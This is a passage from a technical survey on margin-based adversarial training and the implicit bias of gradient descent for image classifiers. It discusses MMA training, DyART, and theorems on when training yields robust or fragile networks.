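Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the logit margin at $x$ and $\delta^*$ the shortest successful perturbation. At $x + \delta^*$, the true class's logit equals the largest other logit, so $g_\theta = 0$. A small gradient step that raises $g_\theta$ at that point makes the network classify $x + \delta^*$ correctly, which moves the boundary outward there. If no other boundary point was equally close, a small enough step also keeps the rest of the boundary beyond the old input-space margin, so that margin grows. In their main theorem, Ding and colleagues state this precisely for a loss equal to $-g_\theta$, so lowering the loss at $x + \delta^*$ increases the input-space margin.

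When the norm and $g_\theta$ are both twice continuously differentiable near $\delta^*$, they obtain the gradient itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(x, y) = C \, \nabla_\theta\, g_\theta(x + \delta^*),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on how steeply the logit margin falls at the boundary. (Their printed version lacks a minus sign that their own proof implies.) The proof also requires $\delta^*$ to be unique and a matrix of second derivatives to be invertible, so that the nearest boundary point shifts smoothly as the weights change.

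ReLU networks and the $\ell_\infty$ norm violate the smoothness condition. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result with a different argument. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the current margin. Among all perturbations of size up to $\epsilon_0$, the lowest logit margin is zero, at $\delta^*$. This set of perturbations doesn't depend on the weights, so a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth functions applies. Unless the weights are at a local minimum, some change to them raises the lowest logit margin above zero. The network then classifies every point within $\epsilon_0$ correctly, so the new margin is larger than $\epsilon_0$. This proves that some direction increases the margin, but not how much a step in that direction will increase it.

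In both versions, it matters that the nearest boundary point is unique. Suppose the logit margin is $g(x) = 1 + \theta x - x^2$, the input is $x = 0$ and $\theta$ starts at 0. The boundary points are $-1$ and $1$, both at distance 1 from the input. At $x = 1$, raising $\theta$ raises $g$, so an update computed there increases $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.2$, the boundary points are $-0.905$ and $1.105$. The right-hand point has moved away from the input, but the left-hand point has moved closer, so the input-space margin has dropped from 1 to 0.905. Lowering $\theta$ instead moves the right-hand point closer, so no small change to $\theta$ increases this margin.

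Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) identified a similar problem in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues had derived, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the loss at any learning rate. The adversarial loss is the highest loss over all allowed perturbations, so when several tie for the highest, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another. Exact ties may be rare for real images, but a near-tie causes the same problem if the step is large compared with the difference between the losses.

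Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction, which increased robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using averages over the batch. They state that current theory can't explain why. This result suggests that a flaw in the justification for an update rule doesn't necessarily make the rule worse in practice.

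### From the logit margin to cross-entropy

The logit margin depends only on the strongest rival, and its gradient jumps whenever another class takes over that position. Ding and colleagues found these gradients unstable in training. They replaced the maximum over the rivals with a smooth function, which gives the soft logit margin

$$\Phi(x) = f_y(x) - \log \sum_{j \neq y} \exp f_j(x).$$

With $K$ classes it satisfies

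$$g(x) - \log(K-1) \;\leq\; \Phi(x) \;\leq\; g(x).$$

If the true class has logit 5 and the two other classes have logits 3 and 2, the logit margin is 2 and the soft logit margin is 1.69. The difference between the two margins is greatest when all the other classes have the same logit. With ten classes, this maximum is $\log 9$, about 2.2.

Since $\Phi$ never exceeds $g$, it falls to zero no later than $g$ on any path away from the input. The distance to the nearest point where $\Phi = 0$ is therefore a lower bound on the margin. The bound is tighter when the logits are steeper, so a network can tighten it by scaling up its logits, which shrinks the effect of the 2.2 without moving the true boundary. Some of the apparent gain in a soft margin can therefore come from scaling, but the soft margin never exceeds the true margin.

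The last substitution replaces the soft logit margin $\Phi$ with cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy, with respect to either the weights or the input, equals the gradient of $-\Phi$ multiplied by the total probability that the network assigns to the wrong classes. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction. On the soft boundary, where $\Phi = 0$, the exponentials of the wrong classes' logits add up to the exponential of the true class's logit, so that probability is exactly one half. If the search for each perturbation ends on this boundary, switching to cross-entropy halves every example's gradient and leaves the examples' relative influence unchanged.

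However, MMA training omits the factor $C$ from the margin's gradient, and $C$ varies between examples. MMA training therefore follows the right direction for each example but weights the examples differently than its objective requires.

### Searching for the perturbation

To find $\delta^*$ approximately, Ding and colleagues use adaptive-norm PGD, which works in three steps:

1. Run PGD with a starting budget $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ to obtain a perturbation.
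2. Keep its direction and discard its length.
3. If the network still classifies the perturbed input correctly, look for the boundary farther out along that direction, up to a maximum length. Otherwise look between the clean input and the perturbed one. The search uses bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval and keeps the half where $\Phi$ crosses zero.

On CIFAR-10 they use ten PGD steps and ten bisection steps, with a maximum length of $1.05\,d_{\max}$. The bisection shrinks the interval by a factor of 1,024, so when $d_{\max}$ is 32/255, it locates the crossing to within about 0.03/255 along the chosen direction. If the search finds no successful perturbation, they treat the margin as larger than the threshold and leave the example out of the margin term.

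Bisection corrects the perturbation's length but not its direction. Suppose a perturbation $(a, b)$ changes the logit margin to $1 - \max\{a/2,\; b^3\}$. The boundary lies at distance 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the $\ell_2$ margin is 1. With a starting budget of 0.5, PGD does best by moving along the first coordinate, which lowers the logit margin to 0.75, whereas moving along the second lowers it only to 0.875. Bisection then extends the perturbation along the first coordinate and returns a length of 2, twice the true margin. With a starting budget of 2, moving along the second coordinate lowers the logit margin far more, and bisection shortens the perturbation to the correct length of 1.

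The best direction can thus depend on the starting budget, which is a reason to begin near the margin. The training loop stores a length for every training example, initially a small common value, and for each batch it

- separates the examples that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong;
- runs the search on each correct example, starting from its stored length, and replaces that length with the new one;
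- keeps the perturbed input if the new length is below $d_{\max}$;
- takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy of the perturbed inputs and the misclassified clean ones.

In the example with two coordinates, the first visit would store a length of 2. The second visit would start from 2 and find the true margin, if the weights had not changed in the meantime.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) also sets per-example budgets, estimating a radius for each example during training. The average radius settled at around 11/255, above the usual 8/255, and the spread widened as training went on, with some radii well above 8/255 and others below it. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks examples by the network's confidence and uses the ranking to allocate budgets. This avoids searching for the boundary, but confidence is a function of the logits,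 so the ranking need not match the order of the true margins.

### Why MMA training needs an extra loss on clean inputs

For a correctly classified example, the loss described so far involves the network only at the perturbed input, so it doesn't directly reward a high logit margin at the clean one. Ding and colleagues found that the loss became very flat around the inputs. They attacked 50 training and 50 test images with a budget of 8/255, kept the attacks that failed, and plotted the loss between each clean image and its perturbed version. The loss varied less than in a network from ordinary adversarial training. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so this flatness weakened the search for $\delta^*$, and the weight updates then used poor estimates of the nearest boundary point.

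They therefore added the cross-entropy of all the clean inputs, with a weight of 1/3 against 2/3 for the MMA loss. This was the best of the three weightings they tried. Raising the logit margin at the clean input makes it fall more steeply to zero at the boundary, which gives PGD a larger gradient to follow.

The effect also appeared in attacks on the finished networks. A CIFAR-10 network trained with $d_{\max} = 32/255$ and no extra clean term classified 53.7% of test images correctly under direct PGD attacks at 8/255. When Ding and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on other networks, accuracy fell to 46.3%. Adding the clean term reduced this difference from 7.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Although the added term is a loss on clean images, it lowered accuracy on those images from 86.1% to 84.4%, while the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight budgets rose from 28.4%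 to 29.4%. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a steeper loss, which leads to stronger attacks during training and so shifts the emphasis toward robustness. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they don't separate the effect of stronger attacks from the other effects of the added term.

### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Ding and colleagues also prove a theorem about ordinary adversarial training. Let $\rho$ be the lowest logit margin within the budget $\epsilon$ before an update, and suppose the update raises that lowest value. The distance at which the logit margin first falls to $\rho$ then cannot shrink. How this distance relates to the margin depends on the budget:

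- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, $\rho$ is zero and the distance is the margin itself.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, $\rho$ is zero or positive. The logit margin reaches $\rho$ no later than zero, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, $\rho$ is zero or negative, and the distance is an upper bound.

Raising either bound may still reduce the margin. Suppose the logit margin in the most dangerous direction is $1 - r$ at distance $r$ from the input, so the margin is 1. Each update in the following table raises the lowest logit margin within the budget, which is the goal of adversarial training.

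| Budget | Logit margin after the update | Lowest value within the budget | Distance in the theorem | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.6 - 2r$ | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.55 (lower bound) | 1 → 0.8 |
| 1 | $1.2 - r$ | 0 → 0.2 | 1 → 1.2 (exact) | 1 → 1.2 |
| 2 | $0.25 - 0.5r$ | −1 → −0.75 | 2 → 2.5 (upper bound) | 1 → 0.5 |

The first and last updates both reduce the margin. If the budget is smaller than the margin, the logit margin stays positive for every perturbation within the budget, so the margin cannot fall below 0.5. The theorem gives no such lower bound when the budget exceeds the margin, and the margin could then shrink almost to zero while the adversarial loss improves.

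The theorem uses the logit margin as the loss and assumes that the attack finds the true worst case. For cross-entropy, the lower-bound result holds approximately if the budget is no larger than the soft margin. PGD uses only the direction of the input gradient, so it finds the same perturbation with cross-entropy as with the soft logit margin. The two losses also give weight updates in the same direction.

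Margins are small at the start of training, so a large fixed budget exceeds many of them at first, which is the unfavorable case. Ding and colleagues concluded that starting small should help, and they tested a schedule that raises a single budget, shared by all examples, from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). On CIFAR-10, the schedule made training possible at a budget of 24/255, where training with a fixed budget had failed. MMA training instead gives each example its own budget.

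### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights follow a path $\theta(t)$. For a correctly classified input $x$, let $\hat{x}(t)$ be the nearest boundary point and $R(t)$ its distance from $x$. They define the speed of the boundary relative to $x$ as the rate of change of $R$, so a positive speed means the margin is growing.

The speed follows from two facts about $\hat{x}$. The first is that it stays on the boundary, so $g(\hat{x}(t), \theta(t)) = 0$ at all times. Differentiating this with respect to time gives

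$$\nabla_x g \cdot \hat{x}'(t) + \nabla_\theta g \cdot \theta'(t) = 0.$$

The second is that $\hat{x}$ is the closest boundary point, so moving away from $x$ is also the direction in which $g$ falls fastest, in the chosen norm. For norms that are smooth there, the gradient of the distance at $\hat{x}$ is $-\nabla_x g / \|\nabla_x g\|_q$. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat{x}, \theta) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(\hat{x}, \theta)\|_q}.$$

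Xu and colleagues computed these speeds during adversarial training and found the boundary moving toward many inputs that were already close to it. Since the formula holds for any direction of change in the weights, it also gives the gradient of the margin:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat{x}, \theta)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(\hat{x}, \theta)\|_q}.$$

For smooth norms, this agrees with Ding and colleagues' result, and $C$ is one over the dual norm. Xu and colleagues also cover $\ell_\infty$, the norm used in most CIFAR-10 benchmarks. In this case, the input gradient at $\hat{x}$ can be nonzero only in coordinates that have already changed by the full amount $R$. If it were nonzero in any other coordinate, changing that coordinate further would let the others change less, and a closer boundary point would exist. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient therefore sums over only the coordinates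 at the limit, and the formula still holds.

The expression has the same form as the update of Elsayed and colleagues with its frozen denominator, except that it uses the boundary point instead of the clean input. Freezing the denominator removes a term containing second derivatives. This term is proportional to $g$, which is zero at the boundary, so omitting it there causes no error.

The choice between the two inputs can make a large difference. Take the score $2 - x^2$ again, but make the constant adjustable, so that $g(x) = \theta - x^2$ with $\theta = 2$ and $x = 0.1$. The nearest boundary point is $\sqrt{\theta}$ and the margin is $\sqrt{\theta} - 0.1$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is

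$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.354.$$

The formula gives the same answer, because at the boundary the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ is 1 and its slope in $x$ has size $2\sqrt{2}$. The linearized distance is $(\theta - x^2)/(2x)$, whose derivative with respect to $\theta$ at $x = 0.1$ is $1/0.2 = 5$. Raising $\theta$ from 2 to 2.1 therefore increases the margin by 0.035 but the linearized distance by 0.5. The denominator doesn't depend on $\theta$ in this case, so the whole discrepancy comes from using the slope at the example instead of at the boundary.

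### DyART's soft boundary and cost function

Finding the nearest point on the exact boundary requires a separate linear approximation for each rival class, so the cost of every search step grows with the number of classes. DyART uses a soft boundary instead, where the function

$$\Phi_\beta(x) = f_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j \neq y} \exp(\beta f_j(x))$$

equals zero. Each step then needs only one gradient. At $\beta = 1$ this is the soft logit margin of MMA training. Xu and colleagues use $\beta = 5$, which reduces the largest possible gap between the soft and plain logit margins to $\log(K-1)/5$, or 0.44 for ten classes. They conclude that increasing soft margins increases the exact ones as well. Strictly, a larger soft margin raises the level below which the exact margin can't fall, and the exact margin could still shrink toward that level.

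They adapt FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, for the search and run it for 20 steps. In their timing test on a small residual network, one training iteration took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps and 46 for ordinary training.

The loss adds a cost on the soft margins to the average cross-entropy of the clean inputs. For a batch of $n$ examples it is

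$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i:\, \Phi_\beta(x_i) > 0} h(R_i), \qquad h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R}, & R < r_0, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $R_i$ is the soft margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the robustness term. The threshold $r_0$ excludes examples whose boundary is already far away. Below it, an example's influence is its margin gradient multiplied by $e^{-\alpha R}$, so smaller margins count for more. The reasoning is that an update often can't increase every margin at once. When it has to trade some against others, a cost that falls steeply at small margins makes it more likely that those will grow.

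With the settings Xu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, DyART gives small margins only slightly more weight than larger ones below the threshold. They set $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the factor $e^{-\alpha R}$ falls only from 1 to 0.83 as the margin $R$ grows from 0 to $r_0$. They also tried $\alpha = 0$, which weights all margins below the threshold equally, as MMA training's original hinge does, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was about the same (54.8% against 54.7%). The exponential weighting therefore explains little of DyART's performance at that budget. The better gradient, the tighter soft boundary and the stronger search are more plausible sources of any advantage over MMA training.

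DyART can't start from random weights, because the soft margin exists only where $\Phi_\beta$ is positive. In an untrained network with ten nearly equal logits, $\Phi_\beta$ is about $-0.44$ everywhere, so no example would have a soft margin. Xu and colleagues begin with a burn-in period of ten epochs of ordinary training. They report that a burn-in learning rate of 0.1 worked, but with a rate of 0.001, DyART sometimes drove accuracy very low and failed to train.

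### When the search misses the nearest point

Both margin theorems assume that the search has found the nearest boundary point. For a deep network, finding that point is a non-convex problem, so the search can stop at a boundary point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall. Fixed-budget training has a similar weakness. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so training can't proceed.

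Xu and colleagues point out that their formula remains valid at a locally nearest point. It then describes the distance to that part of the boundary, which may not be the margin. If the true nearest point is elsewhere, an update can increase the measured distance while the margin stays the same or falls. The nearest point can also jump to a distant part of the boundary during training, and a locally nearest point can disappear. The derivative therefore describes only the effect of a very small step.

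Xu and colleagues also checked how good their search was. In $\ell_\infty$, a point passed if its logit margin was close to zero, the coordinates at the limit had gradients of the right sign, and most of the remaining coordinates had gradients near zero. With 100 steps on the exact boundary, about 85% of the points for correctly classified inputs passed. With 20 steps, almost none met the last condition. For training, which uses 20 steps on the soft boundary, they dropped that condition. About 95% of the points then passed, and they discarded the others.

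The dropped condition makes the formula work in $\ell_\infty$ because it allows the $\ell_1$ norm of the whole gradient to replace the sum over the coordinates at the limit. When the condition fails, the weight in DyART's update is no longer exact. Even with perfect local optimality, there could still be a closer point in another direction. Whether the updates increase real margins therefore has to be tested empirically, and attacks that measure those margins involve the same non-convex search.

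The theorems also consider one example at a time. In training, an update adds up the gradients of a whole batch, so the gradients of other examples may outweigh the one that would enlarge a given example's margin. None of the theorems covers inputs outside the training set.

### Four update rules compared

Brooks and colleagues describe DyART as a more complicated version of the linearized loss, with several improvements that they add one at a time in their experiments. These two methods and the two described between them all raise a plain or soft logit margin at some input, with some weight. The table below gives the input and weight that each method uses for a correctly classified example, leaving out factors that are the same for all examples and the separate losses on clean inputs.

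The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to $\theta - x^2$ at $\theta = 2$. The derivative of this score with respect to $\theta$ is 1 at every input, so the update equals the weight. The calculations use a fixed budget of 0.5, $\alpha = 0$, and thresholds high enough to include both inputs.

| Method | Input at which it takes the parameter gradient | Weight | Update at $x = 0.1$ | Update at $x = 1$ |
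|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized loss | Clean input $x$ | $1/\lVert\nabla_x g(x)\rVert_q$ if the estimated distance is below $\gamma$, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed-budget adversarial training | Worst input found within $\epsilon$ | Probability of the wrong classes at that input | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| MMA training | Nearest soft-boundary point found | $1/2$ if its distance is below $d_{\max}$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
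| DyART | Nearest soft-boundary point found | $e^{-\alpha R}/\lVert\nabla_x \Phi_\beta(\hat{x})\rVert_q$ if $R < r_0$, otherwise 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

The true derivative of the margin is 0.354 for both inputs, because $\sqrt{2}$ is the nearest boundary point for each. The linearized loss gives ten times as much weight to the input farther from the boundary, while fixed-budget training gives more weight to the closer one. MMA training weights them equally, as it should here, but its update depends on the scale of the score. When the score is changed to $\theta^2 - x^4$, which has the same boundary, MMA training's update rises from 0.5 to 2, while DyART's stays at 0.354.

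## Theory of the margins that ordinary training produces

Ordinary training minimizes a classification loss on clean inputs and never measures distance in input space. It could still produce large margins, because many settings of the weights fit the training data and gradient descent favors some of them over others. Researchers call this implicit bias. It favors large margins in linear classifiers, but in neural networks it favors a related quantity that can conflict with distance in input space.

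### Linear classifiers

Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, and gradient descent trains its weights $w$ on the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y w^\top x})$. Lengthening a separating $w$ always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to that of the support vector machine, which maximizes the smallest $\ell_2$ margin in the training set. As the weights grow, each example's loss approaches $e^{-y w^\top x}$, so the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient and, in the limit, alone determine the direction of $w$, as in the support vector machine.

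Convergence is slow. The remaining error after $t$ steps is of order $1/\ln t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps.

The result also concerns only $\ell_2$ margins. Suppose there are two training points in 101 dimensions, $x = (10, 1, \dots, 1)$ in one class and $-x$ in the other. Every gradient is a multiple of $x$, so gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to $x$. The $\ell_2$ margin is then $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1, which is the largest possible. The $\ell_\infty$ margin is only $200/110$, about 1.8, whereas a classifier that uses just the first coordinate has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 10. As *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, Gunasekar and colleagues proved for linear models that each steepest descent algorithm maximizes the margin in its own norm.

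### Margins relative to the size of the weights

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$, for some fixed $L$. A two-layer ReLU network has $L = 2$. With two classes, a single output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ is enough, and $y\,\Phi(\theta; x)$ serves as the logit margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied this logit margin after dividing out the scale of the weights:

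$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

They proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of $\gamma$ increases over time. Combined with later work by Ji and Telgarsky, their analysis describes the limit of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

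A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but it need not be a minimum, even locally.

Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might therefore make networks more robust. For a linear classifier without a bias term, this holds in $\ell_2$ because $\|\theta\|_2$ equals the norm of the input gradient. In a two-layer network with input weights $w_j$ and output weights $v_j$, the gradient norm is at most $\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|_2 \le \frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$, so any example that satisfies the constraint has an $\ell_2$ margin of at least $2/\|\theta\|_2^2$. Smaller weights raise this lower bound, but the margin itself can fall, as it can in adversarial training when the budget is too small.

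*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of this. The training set has 100 examples with 100 coordinates each, and example $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 examples belong to one class and the rest to the other. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, and they add the outputs of the first 50 units and subtract those of the rest. Both output exactly $\pm 1$ on every example. The table uses the smallest parameter norm that can represent each function, found by shifting scale between the two layers.

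| Hidden unit $j$ | $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ | Lower bound on the margin | True $\ell_2$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\; 0.2x_j - 1)$ | 204 | 0.01 | 5 |
| $\max(0,\; 0.1x_j)$ | 20 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The second network has the smaller parameter norm, although its margins are less than a third as large. Because it lacks the bias of $-1$, the units for all the other examples are exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can lower the example's own coordinate by 0.2 and raise the 50 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.2 each, and the effects of these small changes add up. In the first network, a coordinate must rise by 5 before its unit responds. With 10,000 coordinates and examples of length 100, the true margins would be 50 for the first network and 1.4 for the second.

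### Data on which training finds fragile networks

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches non-robust networks on a family of datasets. They assume $m$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, all of length $\sqrt{d}$ and nearly orthogonal, with a fixed share in each class. They also require $m$ to be at most $(d+1)/(3p+3)$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. Under these assumptions, some two-layer ReLU network classifies every example correctly with margins proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. But at every KKT point, whatever the network's width, a perturbation of length at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the prediction on every training example. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, that length stays bounded while the achievable margin grows.

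The same perturbation, up to sign, works for all examples and for all the networks that gradient flow might reach. It points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so moving in this direction affects many units at once.

The theorem applies only to small datasets, and only to the training points. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets by training networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. They trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far beyond the usual stopping point, to approach the limit the theorem describes. At least 92% of the points had outputs within 10% of the smallest output, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ flipped the classification of all those points.

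Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to unseen examples. Their data come from $k$ Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, with nearly orthogonal centers of length $\sqrt{d}$. The training set can be much larger than $d$, but it must contain at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples. With high probability, every KKT point classifies new examples accurately, but a perturbation of length at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the predicted class of nearly all of them. Another two-layer network is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example also withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

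The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector is $1/d$ times the sum of the cluster centers, each multiplied by its label. This classifier separates the classes with outputs of magnitude around 1. Its weight vector has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to cross the boundary. The perturbation can be this small because the classifier responds to all $k$ cluster directions, even though each example depends on only one. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks have the same weakness, even though they could have used separate units for separate clusters.

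These theorems describe the limit of infinite training time. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that, after finitely many steps, gradient descent on similar data brings every hidden unit's weights close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centers. They assume very small initial weights, a fixed output layer and, for $k$ clusters, a dimension of order at least $k^{10}$. For ten clusters that is $10^{10}$, ignoring constants, but the averaging also appeared in their simulation with 3,072 dimensions.

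They also proved that training on cluster labels instead of the two class labels makes the units learn separate clusters, which brings the margins back to order $\sqrt{d}$. The finer labels don't guarantee this by themselves, because some networks classify all the clusters correctly but are still fragile. Gradient descent avoids those networks, so its implicit bias helps here. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer residual network on either ten classes or two merged ones, and compared both on the two-class task. Training on ten classes gave higher robust accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD attacks. This is consistent with the theory, but finer labels could also help in other ways.

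### An activation that changes the outcome

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and changed the hidden units. A unit with weights $w$ in their polynomial ReLU network (pReLU) computes

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$, this activation is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$, raised to the power $p-1$. Suppose a class has six clusters with orthogonal centers of length 1. A unit of length 1 that points toward the average of the centers has a cosine of 0.41 with each one, so its output at each center is 0.41 when $p = 1$ but only 0.07 when $p = 3$. A unit of length 1 aligned with one center outputs 1 at that center for either value of $p$. A larger $p$ therefore favors units that specialize in a single cluster.

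Min and Vidal compared two classifiers built by hand for data in $K$ clusters. The one with averaged directions fails under $\ell_2$ perturbations slightly larger than $1/\sqrt{K}$, while the one with a pReLU unit for each cluster withstands perturbations almost as large as $\sqrt{2}/2$, about 0.71. They conjectured that gradient flow leads a ReLU network to the first classifier and a pReLU network with a suitable $p \geq 3$ to the second, and supported this with simulations and a partial analysis of early training.

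Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the other part for $p > 2$, for networks trained with squared loss on tight clusters of equal size, starting from small weights balanced between the layers. It also showed that no classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt{2}/2$ on these data, so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible, even without training on adversarial examples.

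The pReLU network is also homogeneous, so a bias toward a small parameter norm can lead to robust or fragile networks, depending on the architecture and data. Min and Vidal found in 2024 that robust accuracy rose with $p$ on MNIST digits labeled only as odd or even. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the cluster theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### How far these theorems reach

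Many practical networks are not homogeneous, because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and biases in later layers combine terms that scale differently with the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends Lyu and Li's result to networks that are nearly homogeneous, if the training loss becomes small enough. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's result to other steepest descent algorithms, each of which increases its own version of the margin once training accuracy is perfect. These results still concern the logit margin relative to a norm of the weights.

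The proofs of fragility are much narrower, covering two-layer networks, two classes, $\ell_2$ perturbations and nearly orthogonal data or clusters. They show that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists, but not that this is why deep image classifiers are fragile.

Results about the limit may also describe a network poorly after a realistic amount of training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyzed a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$. The best boundary is at 0, where both margins are 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every starting point the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

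Smorodinsky and colleagues' update rules let us estimate how the margin changes during training. With initial weights of 2.5 and $-0.5$, zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the boundary starts at 0, so the smaller margin is already 1. It falls to about 0.83 after 500 steps, recovers to 0.90 after roughly 100,000 and would take around $10^{44}$ to reach 0.99. They call this rate prohibitively slow. Here the slow rate mostly affects the last tenth of the margin, but the example also shows that training can reduce a margin long before its implicit bias starts to increase it.

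### The implicit bias of adversarial training

For a linear classifier, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation within a budget $\epsilon$ lowers $y w^\top x$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore minimizes the logistic loss of $y w^\top x - \epsilon\|w\|_1$. If some linear classifier has all its training margins above $\epsilon$, the weights converge to the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \; \min_i \left( y_i w^\top x_i - \epsilon \|w\|_1 \right).$$

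Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) strengthens the result and proves faster convergence. Its proof starts from an inequality that holds for any step size.

The solution is a compromise between the two norms. For the earlier pair of points with 101 coordinates, its weights are the coordinates of $x$ with $\epsilon$ subtracted from each and any negative results replaced with zero.

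| Training budget $\epsilon$ | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

A budget of 1 is enough to give the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ margin of 10, because it removes all 100 weak coordinates from the classifier.

With an $\ell_2$ budget, the perturbation subtracts the same amount from the margin for every $w$ of length 1, so the best direction is the same as in ordinary training. However, in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient methods reach a large margin in polynomially many steps with adversarial examples, but may need exponentially many without them.

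Lyu and Zhu (2022) extended the analysis to homogeneous networks in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a problem like Lyu and Li's, but with attacked inputs in the constraints. If the attacks were exact, these constraints would force every training margin above $\epsilon$. The objective is again the parameter norm, so it does not directly favor margins larger than that.

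### Whether large margins are possible

If two images from different classes were almost identical, no training method could produce large margins on both. Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

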